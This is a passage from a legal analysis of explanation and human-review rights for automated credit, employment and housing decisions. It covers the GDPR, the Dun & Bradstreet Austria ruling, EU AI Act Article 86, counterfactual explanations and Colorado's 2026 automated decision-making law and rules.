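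Article 18(8) also doesn't specify how long an officer must spend on the review, which documents the officer must read or whether a different person must make the second decision. An officer might type the same data into the same model and confirm the same result, even though the model has no field for a house move. Courts could reject that as a symbolic review, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber's, but they have had almost no time to interpret rules that were due to apply only last month. An applicant may also have to wait for her own country to pass the laws the directive requires, because she generally can't sue a private lender under the directive itself.

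Górski doubts that the explanation will help applicants if lenders treat it as a technical exercise. In his example, a method reports that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection. This may describe the model correctly without showing that the lender was entitled to count the applicant's age. He wants the right to be read broadly, so that the lender must also justify the decision under the relevant legal rules, and warns that the right could otherwise become a "regulatory fiction".

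The Directive sets a standard that applicants can use to judge a lender's justification. Lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. An EU applicant who learns that the age of her car counted against her could argue that it wasn't relevant or proportionate, while a US applicant can often do little about it. A lender that expects to defend its answer may want a person to consider the applicant's argument first.

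### Article 86 and the role of the software

The AI Act's original proposal gave affected people no right to an explanation, which was one reason Metikoš wanted a broad reading of the GDPR in 2023. Lawmakers added such a right, Article 86, late in the drafting. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and many that employers use to manage workers. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

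The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. Having to explain the system's role should make a nominal sign-off harder to hide. If a lender told an applicant that a loan officer had made the decision, but left out that the software had proposed it and the officer had approved it without reading it, the lender would not be clearly explaining the software's role.

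But the lender could give an honest account and do nothing more, because Article 86 doesn't entitle the applicant to have anyone reconsider the decision. Other parts of the Act require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight of those systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but an overseer can comply without reading each applicant's file.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that credit scoring therefore falls under the Consumer Credit Directive. That seems right for the car loan, and the applicant is better off under the Directive because it also gives her a review. It is less convincing for a mortgage, which the Directive excludes. If a bank officer considers an AI score and refuses someone a mortgage, that person may still need Article 86.

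Drivers may benefit more from a separate directive on platform work, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and its duty to explain covers decisions that software made or merely supported. Uber's reviewers could not remove that duty by agreeing with the software. Courts would still have to decide whether the person making a suspension decision did more than click to approve it.

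### The digital omnibus proposals

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two packages of changes to EU digital law, known together as the digital omnibus. One would amend the AI Act and the other the GDPR.

The high-risk rules for systems such as credit scoring were due to apply on 2 August 2026 unless lawmakers agreed in time to delay them, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's guide *Digital Omnibus package* (February 2026). The Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Negotiators for the Commission, Parliament and member states reached a provisional agreement on the AI package on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Such an agreement changes the law only after Parliament and the member states formally adopt it.

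A delay of this kind makes it unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Commission proposed postponing the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set out duties for the organisations that build and use them, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. An applicant refused a loan could argue that her right to an explanation began in August 2026 as planned. The lender could reply that its software doesn't legally count as high-risk until the postponed definition applies.

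The other package would have made it easier for companies to use solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission would no longer frame Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, also saw a move away from a general ban. The contract exception currently requires that the automated decision be "necessary" for a contract, which a lender may struggle to show if it could reasonably use a loan officer. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

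Member states resisted the proposed weakening of Article 22. Their officials were due to examine the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 27 February, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of the first compromise had dropped the change. Truth on the Market wrote in June that the two packages had "diverged sharply", with the AI changes provisionally agreed. The Commission's version of Article 22 was still a proposal.

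That version might have reduced one reason for nominal sign-off, because a lender that could openly automate its refusals would no longer need an officer to sign off on them just to avoid the prohibition. But the lender would still have owed applicants human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, and it could have tried to avoid those duties by claiming that an officer had decided.

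## The Dun and Bradstreet Austria ruling

In Schufa, the Court of Justice decided when a credit score counts as an automated decision, but left open what the company must then tell the person it scored. That question came before the Court in a dispute over an Austrian phone contract worth €10 a month.

### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer identified only as CK. A mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with CK because an automated assessment had rated CK a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells such assessments, had produced the rating.

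CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order, arguing that anything it had not already told her was protected as a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court found that this did not let her understand how D&B reached her score, and that the company should at least have explained properly why it could not tell her more.

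That decision was final, but D&B sent nothing further. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused because it thought D&B had already told her enough. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what D&B must hand over. Its expert proposed this minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula for the score;
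- the value D&B gave her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the answer. That would probably have meant showing her other people's data.

The information D&B had sent CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's information was false. In February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice how much D&B had to disclose and whether CK must be able to verify it (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). The Vienna court reasoned that if she could not verify it, any company could send incorrect information and the right would be useless.

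The Court of Justice waited until it had ruled in Schufa, then gave judgment on 27 February 2025. By then, CK had been trying to enforce the 2019 decision for more than five years, during which the phone contract would have cost her about €640.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, not in Article 15(1)(h), which covers the logic of automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) described such a right as not legally binding. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result.

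The Court began by comparing translations of the article. Some stress that the information must be useful, and others that it must be relevant or important. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam appeal court had used differences between translations to narrow the right, although the question there was which decisions the right covers.

Under the ruling, a company must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data to reach a specific result. Just sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because most people would understand neither. The company also can't use the complexity of its methods as an excuse, and the CFPB rejected the same excuse in its 2022 circular.

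The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "without the unpaid bill, your score would have been 58". The Court did not require this form.

The judgment requires a description that lets the person understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but the summary is not binding. A company might therefore claim that a list of data is enough, though that would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment, which required D&B to explain how it had reached CK's actual result.

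The Court dealt with the contradiction in CK's case in two parts. If D&B had failed to give her the credit profile it sent to the phone operator, she could demand a copy, because the profile is her personal data. If the two results differed, D&B also had to explain the procedure that produced the unfavourable one, so a company can't comply by explaining a different, more favourable calculation.

But the Court did not give CK a way to verify the explanation herself. The Vienna court had asked whether she must be able to establish that the decision followed from the information D&B gave her. The Court replied that she could check the accuracy of her personal data under another part of Article 15, a narrower protection. CK knew something was wrong because a very good score did not fit a refusal. A false explanation that fitted the refusal would not have alerted her.

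The Court also connected the explanation to human review. It said that when a decision is solely automated, the main purpose of the explanation is to help the person state her view and contest the decision under Article 22. An explanation too vague to help her do this therefore does not serve its main purpose.

### Trade secrets and the Austrian exclusion

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this general exclusion. Someone has to weigh the company's interests against the customer's in each case, and a country can't decide the result in advance.

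A company that considers information secret must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure protects other people's data. An official could therefore examine the comparison scores the Vienna expert wanted, without showing them to CK.

This gives customers some of the outside checking that refused applicants in the United States usually lack. An official who has both the formula and the company's letter can check whether the letter matches the formula. But someone normally has to complain first, and the official may need technical help, as the Vienna court did. The official examines what the company must disclose, not whether the customer deserved the contract.

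Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority wrote to the trade association for financial service providers (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It warned that a blanket description of scoring methods would probably not be enough and that answers must address the individual's own case. It also told companies to be ready to hand over their trade secrets and reminded them that it could fine those that failed to answer properly.

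### What Austrian courts did next

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The Vienna court does not appear to have published a final decision in CK's case, so it is unclear whether D&B ever gave her a proper explanation.

Other cases were waiting for the ruling, including at least one that Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) had paused. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2025), a study of disputes across the EU, sorts the questions they raise into three groups: the scope of the right, its content, and how to balance it against other interests. The Court of Justice said a good deal about content and balancing in its ruling, and several Austrian disputes since then have depended on scope.

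In one case, a credit agency denied making automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court rejected this claim on the same grounds as in Schufa and found that the agency had breached Article 15(1)(h).

A decision published by the privacy campaign group noyb (2025) went further, finding that a company had violated a man's rights by automatically calculating a "RiskIndicator" about him and passing it on. The company had also failed to tell him about the automated decision or its logic. Because the decision also found a breach of Article 22, the company could not have put everything right by sending a better explanation.

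Austria's highest administrative court then made the right harder to use. In April 2019, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score. It used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by instalment or invoice, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. Two years later the man asked the credit agency for an explanation, and both the data protection authority and the Federal Administrative Court ruled in his favour. The agency appealed, asking somewhat sarcastically whether it was enough that the agency might "somehow, somewhere, sometime perhaps" have contributed to an automated decision about him.

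On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned the lower court's ruling, which had favoured the man. The lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete automated decision that significantly affected him, and the possibility of such a decision was not enough. The judges relied on Schufa and their own earlier decisions, and did not discuss the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

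CK would probably have passed this test, since the phone operator refused her a contract because of her score. But a shopper may see only that an online shop doesn't offer him payment by invoice. The shop knows whether the score caused this, while the credit agency may know only that it sold the score. The shopper might therefore need an explanation from the shop before he can demand one from the agency, and a company that says little about its refusals makes this harder.

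Article 86 of the AI Act won't fill this gap soon. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the digital omnibus of July 2026 postponed the relevant high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and treats Article 86 as following the same timetable in practice. Until then, customers not covered by the consumer credit rules will depend mainly on Article 15 of the GDPR.

### Two answers to the same customer

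Suppose a scoring company receives a request from a customer like CK. Both of the following replies are invented. The first is a template:

> We calculate credit scores using recognised statistical methods. Your score reflects several factors, including your age, address and payment history, to which we give equal weight. Our clients make their own decisions about whether to offer you a contract.

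The second tries to meet the Court's standard:

> On 3 March we told your phone company that your score was 41 out of 100. We calculated it from your date of birth, your address and an unpaid bill for €85, which a debt collector reported in 2023. The bill lowered your score most. Without it, you would have scored 58. If you lived in an area where people miss fewer payments, you would have scored 46. The phone company tells us that it refuses customers who score below 50. The score of 82 that we sent you in January came from a different calculation, which gave all three factors equal weight. The calculation for phone companies gives much more weight to unpaid bills.

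The company could send the first reply to anyone. It resembles what D&B told CK, and the Austrian authority's letter suggests that it would fail. The second reply lets the customer see that the bill was decisive and that moving house would not have been enough. She can also check whether the bill was hers.

The second reply might still not be enough, since the Court said only that showing the effect of different data could be sufficient. The scoring company may also not know the phone company's cutoff, in which case it can tell the customer what would have raised her score, but not what would have got her the contract.

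Most of the second reply could also come from a template with blanks. The software only has to run the model again without the unpaid bill to fill in the figure of 58. So the ruling makes it risky to send everyone the same text, but it does not stop a company from reusing the same sentences with different numbers.

The paragraph about the score of 82 is harder to automate. Somebody at the company would have to find out why the two calculations disagreed, and might discover a mistake. But that person would be investigating the scoring system. Once the company knew the answer, it could reuse the paragraph for every customer who had received both scores.

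The ruling therefore requires the explanation to describe the real calculation (match) and allows an outsider to check it (test), but it doesn't require anyone to work out reasons before the refusal (formation). The customer has to ask for the explanation, and her request goes to the scoring company. Like Schufa, that company can correct a score but can't offer her the contract.

The customer needs the separate right to human intervention to get a new decision. A good explanation can make that later review more serious because it lets her dispute a specific fact. An employee can easily answer "I dispute my score" by saying that the score is correct, but has to look at the record to give a sensible answer to "the €85 bill belongs to the previous tenant".

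### Górski's case for justification

Górski objects that an accurate explanation need not justify counting someone's age. The objection also applies to counterfactuals, since the Court might accept a notice telling an applicant that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger.

Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score with a judge who consults an expert. Polish judges usually follow expert opinions, but a judge can't justify a judgment by writing that the expert decided the case. No one expects the judge to describe which neurons fired, either. Górski thinks a bank should likewise set out the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

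This would take more thought than listing factors, at least if a person had to make the argument. But a justification alone may not reveal why the decision was made. A lender could refuse an applicant because of his age and then write a lawful-sounding argument about his income, much as Schauer's judges look for legal support after sensing the outcome. The applicant would never learn that his age had mattered. The Court gave such applicants a better chance of finding out by requiring an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

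The two duties work best together, with the explanation identifying the facts whose use the lender must then justify. The Court moved slightly in this direction by drawing on guidelines under which, as Górski notes, companies should also say why they consider each category of data pertinent. However, a company could write one general justification for using age and send it to everyone.

Górski also expects that language models could write these justifications from case data, the output of explanation tools and a set of logical rules to reduce errors. That may make the letters clearer, but it would also remove the main reason to think that a duty to justify leads to human review, because nobody at the lender would need to find the argument convincing.

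*An Uninterpretable Right* criticises explanation rights more broadly, as a "reassuring but ultimately misleading response" to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. The criticism is persuasive when someone refused by a model wants to know the kind of motive a human decision-maker would have. But CK needed to know only which data D&B had used and why one calculation made her look reliable while another did not. D&B could answer both questions without claiming that its software used legal reasoning.

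*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines what European law requires of explanation methods. The Court's words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, but the Court did not choose among the conflicting tests of faithfulness described earlier.

Counterfactual explanations avoid part of this problem. Anyone with access to the model can check the statement "without the unpaid bill, you would have scored 58" by running the model again. Nobody has to agree on how to divide the credit or blame among several factors. But the company still has to choose which change to tell the customer about.

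### When a true counterfactual is no help

Software usually finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to someone's data that would reverse the decision, though many other changes might also reverse it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience. It would also have accepted him if he were white. Kenji can use the first fact to improve his chances, and the second as grounds to demand that the employer withdraw its decision.

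An employer that expects a dispute would prefer to tell Kenji about the year of experience. Huang and Grote call this kind of selection "explanation hacking", a term they borrow from earlier work. The Court's ruling does little to prevent it, because the company writes the explanation and the Court did not say which changes the explanation must mention.

A longer list would help but could quickly become unmanageable. A model might reject a Black woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but accepted as a white man. To detect this, the company must test changing race and sex together as well as separately. With five suspect characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to test.

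Huang and Grote also consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. CK's case supports this, because D&B could have truthfully told her how a different address would have affected her favourable score without revealing anything about the unfavourable one.

Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that explanations alone can justify overturning a decision. They would also tell an applicant how often equally well-supported models disagree about her. Suppose a lender could reasonably have chosen any of 100 models, of which 40 would approve her and 60 would refuse her. If she should get the loan, 60 of the models are wrong about her, and if she should not, 40 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

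That is strong evidence for an applicant, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle her to it. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment makes this harder to claim, because a company must explain the procedure it actually applied, and it never applied the other 99 models.

The GDPR offers more help with the other two kinds of evidence they identify. An applicant can obtain her data and correct false information, and she can use her right to state her view to raise a fact that the lender overlooked. She doesn't have to prove an error before asking for human intervention under Article 22. Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence strong enough to start a review and evidence strong enough to reverse the decision. An explanation can help start a review even if it falls well short of justifying a reversal. That is the best defence of the Court's approach, although it assumes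 that the reviewer is willing to look beyond the explanation.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues for stronger rights to evidence using 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and does not claim that access to evidence caused the successes.

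Stewart's classification of the cases is another reason for caution. He coded every case himself, and in borderline cases he counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with well-developed cases were therefore more likely to count as having evidence. The figures fit the view that explanations alone are not enough, but support it only weakly.

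All three works make similar proposals to let the affected person ask the questions. Huang and Grote would let her test the model a limited number of times, using changes she chooses. The limit would make the model harder to reconstruct. Freiesleben and colleagues call such testing "what-if" access, and Stewart wants people to have it before they file a lawsuit. CK could have asked what would happen if D&B removed an old bill or changed her sex, and compared the results with the company's letter.

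This would give customers better evidence than a counterfactual the company selected. It need not involve an employee, because software can run the tests and return the results. Someone at the company would have to consider those results only if the customer used them to contest the decision.

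## Colorado's 2026 law: reasons and human review in one statute

Federal credit law entitles a refused applicant to reasons, but not to human review. Colorado will add a right to human review on 1 January 2027, covering decisions well beyond lending. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, on 14 May 2026. It replaces a 2024 AI act that never took effect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the new law as narrower than the 2024 act, and the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that it centres on transparency and disclosure.

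The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Most health-care organisations are exempt from nearly all of it, and insurers already subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying.

### When software counts as influencing a decision

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as senators amended it on 6 May, applies only when a tool "materially influences" a decision. A tool does this if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. A loan officer's involvement therefore doesn't by itself exempt a refusal from the law, though it can under Article 22 of the GDPR.

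The law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft material for human review. So it probably doesn't apply if an officer decides a case alone and a language model then writes the refusal letter.

Legislators let the attorney general, Phil Weiser, write rules on what counts as material influence. His office, the Colorado Department of Law, published a first draft on 11 August and asked the public to choose between two standards. Under the first, according to the law firm Ogletree, a factor counted unless its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the output counted if it was a "substantial factor". The Chamber preferred this standard. Both included a presumption of material influence that a company could rebut, according to another law firm, Seyfarth.

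SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms, also favoured the second standard. It wanted the rules to say that software doesn't materially influence a decision by selecting cases for human review. That is doubtful, because an officer who receives only the cases flagged by software already knows how the software classified them.

According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the Chamber, the department chose the second standard in its draft of 6 October. The draft would presume material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was "consistent with" it. A firm could rebut this presumption by showing that it consistently applied a fixed cutoff or that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information, or by providing other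 evidence from the time. The cutoff defence makes sense for a plain fact, such as a missing professional licence, but would make little sense for a cutoff on the tool's own score.

Crenshaw objected that the presumption confused correlation with causation. He argued that a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software, so the trigger "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and weakens the incentive to review cases at all. He is right that agreement doesn't prove reliance. But a presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence, and the firm is better placed to do that because it has the records, while the applicant has only a letter.

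The department adopted final rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the new presumption, which applies if a tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". He says a recruiter only has to see the score for the presumption to apply. The Chamber had asked the department to replace the condition that the decision match the output with a test of the reviewer's independence. Removing that condition while keeping the presumption makes the presumption wider. A recruiter who rejects the candidate the software ranked first would now have to show that the ranking played no material part.

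Staney explains that to rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree. Evidence that an officer clicked through a file every twenty seconds would not help the employer much.

The presumption makes having a person sign off in name only a poor way to escape the law, but it may not make the initial decisions more careful. An employer might escape the law by reading every file properly, but, as with the EU's consumer credit rules, it would usually be far cheaper to let software send the letters and review only the cases of the few people who ask.

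### What a refused person must hear about the reviewers

Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the firm must send a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain how to get more information about the tool and the data, and how to use the rights to correct data and request human review. The bill's list doesn't include reasons for the decision. The Colorado Department of Law added those in its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. It revised that draft twice before adopting the rules, so the final wording may differ on the points below.

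The August draft would also make firms describe the role of any human reviewers, which federal credit law doesn't require. In one of the department's examples, a landlord tells a tenant that it used a software score to set her deposit and that an employee reviewed the score and its inputs. In another, an employer tells a software developer that it used an automated system in refusing her a promotion and that two people reviewed the decision. In the examples where nobody was involved, the system is described as the "sole basis" for the decision.

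A sentence about the officer's role would help the car loan applicant only if it showed whether the officer really reviewed the decision or just clicked to accept it. "An employee reviewed the decision" could describe either. The draft requires the description to be accurate and not misleading, so a firm that calls a click a review takes a legal risk. The draft lets firms add statistics about a tool's outputs but doesn't require them to tell the applicant how often reviewers reverse those outputs.

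### Would a template pass?

The August draft requires firms to give the principal reasons "with specificity". They can't use language that is too broad or vague, or just cite internal policies. But the department accepts "credit score and length of employment" and "health condition information" as specific enough. A scholarship letter elsewhere in the draft cites "financial information contained in your bank statements", which could refer to almost anything in them.

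Suppose a landlord's software sends this invented letter to everyone it scores below a cutoff for those two factors:

> We have refused your application to rent the apartment. The principal reasons are your credit score and length of employment. An automated system scored your application, and an employee reviewed the decision.

| Requirement in the August draft | Does the letter meet it? | Can software supply the text? |
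|---|---|---|
| Describe the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Describe the roles of the software and any reviewers | Yes, if an employee really reviewed it | Yes, with the same sentence each time |
| Give specific principal reasons | Yes, in the department's own words | Yes |
| Disclose any score behind the reasons, and the data used to produce it | No | Yes, from the applicant's record |
| Explain her rights and how to use them | No | Yes, with a standard paragraph |

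The letter fails because of what it omits, not because its reasons are vague. The landlord could fix it by adding the paragraph on rights and a line such as "You scored 58 out of 100, based on your credit score of 640 and your eight months in your current job." The software already has those figures.

The rule on scores does improve the letter, since the applicant can check whether eight months is right. It applies whenever a principal reason rests even partly on a profile or score. In the department's example, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because she scored 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of property damage. The landlord must give her that number and explain that it came from her rental history and credit score. The draft is less clear about how far back the explanation must go. A credit score is itself a score about the consumer, but in the example it is treated as raw data, and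 the landlord's explanation doesn't include what lowered it.

Firms must disclose inferences in a similar way. If an employer rejects an applicant because software inferred his socioeconomic status from his work history and location, the employer must identify the inference and the data behind it. The applicant might accept the data but strongly object to the inference. An accurate letter could therefore give him a reason for the rejection that a label such as "employment history" would not, but software could write that letter without human help.

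On request, a firm would also have to provide the scores and inferences it used and name each source of its data, including any data broker's original sources. The Chamber said that some firms couldn't feasibly trace every source and warned that disclosing scores could help people reverse-engineer models. The department kept both requirements in October. It also confirmed, in line with the bill, that the right to correct data doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can correct "eight months" to "eighteen months" but can't demand a better score than 58.

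### Firms that cannot explain their tools

Under the August draft, a firm breaks the disclosure rule if it can't explain how its tool materially influenced a decision, or can't accurately explain the principal reasons for that decision. This standard is much like the CFPB's 2022 position on complex credit models, which has since been withdrawn, but the department put it in a draft of binding rules and applied it to employers and landlords as well as lenders.

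The draft would require companies that build such tools to provide, "as appropriate", instructions for determining the main factors behind an output. A landlord who buys software without these instructions may have to get the reasons for a decision from the vendor.

A firm may withhold legally protected information, such as trade secrets, as long as it tells the applicant. This exception is for firms that know the reasons for a decision and won't disclose them, but an applicant who is told that something is a trade secret can't tell whether the firm knows the reasons. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company in the EU that claims a trade secret must show the information to an authority or court. The Colorado bill doesn't require this, so the attorney general would have to investigate.

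### Lenders and others who already send federal notices

The bill lets a lender send one letter to comply with both federal and Colorado law if its federal notice also meets Colorado's disclosure requirements. Under the more lenient August draft, the lender would have to add only instructions for getting information about the tool and an explanation of the applicant's rights, and send the notice within 30 days of its decision.

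On that approach, the car loan applicant would receive the principal reasons that federal law requires and learn that she could ask for human review. But her lender wouldn't have to describe the officer's role or follow Colorado's rules on inferences and scores. So most loan refusals would leave out the new disclosure about reviewers.

The draft treats notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act the same way, which creates a larger gap for job applicants. In one example, software uses information from a consumer report to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and the employer sends the other 77 the federal notice with Colorado's additions. The federal notice is about the report and doesn't have to give the employer's own reasons, so those 77 people could learn less than if the employer had never bought a report.

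AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, had complained in July that the law was broader than comparable laws and did too little to avoid duplicating them. The combined notice addresses much of that complaint. Business groups, including banks, still raised conflicts with existing laws at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

Colorado's disclosures matter more where federal law requires no notice. The adopted rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports. The August definition of lending services listed neither. Even so, one of the department's examples was a bank that sent a customer's card debt to collections because software inferred she was unlikely to repay. That bank did not have to send her a federal adverse action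 notice, so it had to send the full Colorado disclosure, including the inference.

### What counts as meaningful review

The bill defines meaningful human review as review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must have training, know the tool's limits and the principal factors behind its output, consider relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". Crenshaw told the department that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override. That description omits the requirement to consider evidence and the ban on defaulting, which distinguish real review from merely signing off on the output.

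The definition doesn't mention time. The August draft partly makes up for this by requiring firms to keep timestamps of each review, along with the reviewer's identity and training, the evidence available and a written justification. Where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. Managers may not steer the reviewer, and the firm must protect the reviewer from retaliation. Automated decision-making tools may not assist in the review. The firm has 45 days to finish the review and should suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime if it can.

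The reviewer must also give the applicant reasons specific to the evidence, "not a recitation of the ADMT's general logic". Of the draft's duties to give reasons, this one is the most likely to make someone read the applicant's file, because the reviewer's letter must explain how a person assessed her evidence, whereas the first letter explains what the software did. A reviewer who can't explain why the applicant's account of her house move doesn't matter may have to change the outcome.

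Language models could weaken the effect, because the bill's exclusion for drafting tools arguably lets a reviewer have a model write the justification, even though decision-making tools are not allowed to assist. Timestamps might show that the review took forty seconds, but someone would have to ask for them.

The August draft also allows some thin reviews. The reviewer first decides what kind of review could change the outcome, and the department gives three examples:

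- A landlord's software counts lease violations against a tenant, without knowing that investigations cleared her. The reviewer must consider the evidence she sends.
- A tenant with a clean record and regular payments is refused a renewal. The reviewer suspects a fault in the software and has it audited. If the landlord can't fix it, someone must review her evidence afresh.
- A shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal.

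In the store card case, the department states that the reviewer doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence because the software "functioned as expected". This appears to conflict with the bill, which requires a reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence and not default to the output. A reviewer who only checks that a cutoff worked also can't tell whether it was a good reason to refuse this customer. If the same approach applied to the car loan, the lender could confirm most refusals just by checking that the software worked.

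The applicant's request may determine which kind of review she gets. If she explains that she applied for credit several times because she was moving house, the software probably lacked relevant information and the reviewer should consider her evidence. If she writes only that the decision seems wrong, the reviewer may just test the software. Vague reasons in the first letter therefore do more harm here than in a system without review. "Length of employment" doesn't tell her whether the lender has the wrong start date or thinks eight months is too short, so she may not know what evidence to send.

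### When a firm may refuse to review

A firm owes human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, what is reasonable depends on factors such as the harm to the person, whether it is reversible, the likely value of looking at the evidence, the review's cost and the firm's size. The firm has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If the person faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumes that review is reasonable unless it is impossible or couldn't change the outcome.

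A large lender would struggle to show that a $20 review of a car loan was unreasonable. A shop that offers cards with a $300 limit would have a better argument, especially if thousands of customers asked for review. The defence that review couldn't change the outcome is more troubling. A landlord who never makes exceptions to a cutoff could claim that their own policy makes review pointless. The bill's requirement that reviewers have authority to override decisions is a good answer to this, but a tenant would need the attorney general to make that argument for her. PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules also spell out when companies may decline a request.

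### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in July in asking the department to close loopholes in the statute. In October the groups called the draft rules for automated decisions a positive step, but EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let firms "continue to avoid responsibility", according to EPIC. The department's main answer is to put the burden of proof on firms, both when they deny that software influenced a decision and when they refuse a review, but this helps only if someone asks a firm for that proof.

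Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. The bill creates no new right for individuals to sue, so a person whose employer ignores her request for review can complain but can't enforce the right herself. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation he considers fixable before acting, unless it was knowing or repeated. The 6 May version of the bill gave his department $46,190 for the work in the first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days a week.

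The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between when the final rules were published and when firms' duties began, or some other grace period. In October the department kept the January date, but wrote that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms came into compliance. Crenshaw complained that this promise doesn't bind the department. It may still reassure a firm whose reviewers are careless, since carelessness is usually neither egregious nor intentional.

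xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the 2024 act, before the legislature replaced it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the litigation was continuing and that enforcement remained suspended. The repeal may leave the court little to decide unless xAI turns its challenge against the new act. The department has meanwhile adopted its rules with the 1 January start date in place, and firms that wait for the lawsuit to end risk having no records of their reviews if enforcement begins on time.

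## Templated refusals in court: Canadian visas and US disability claims

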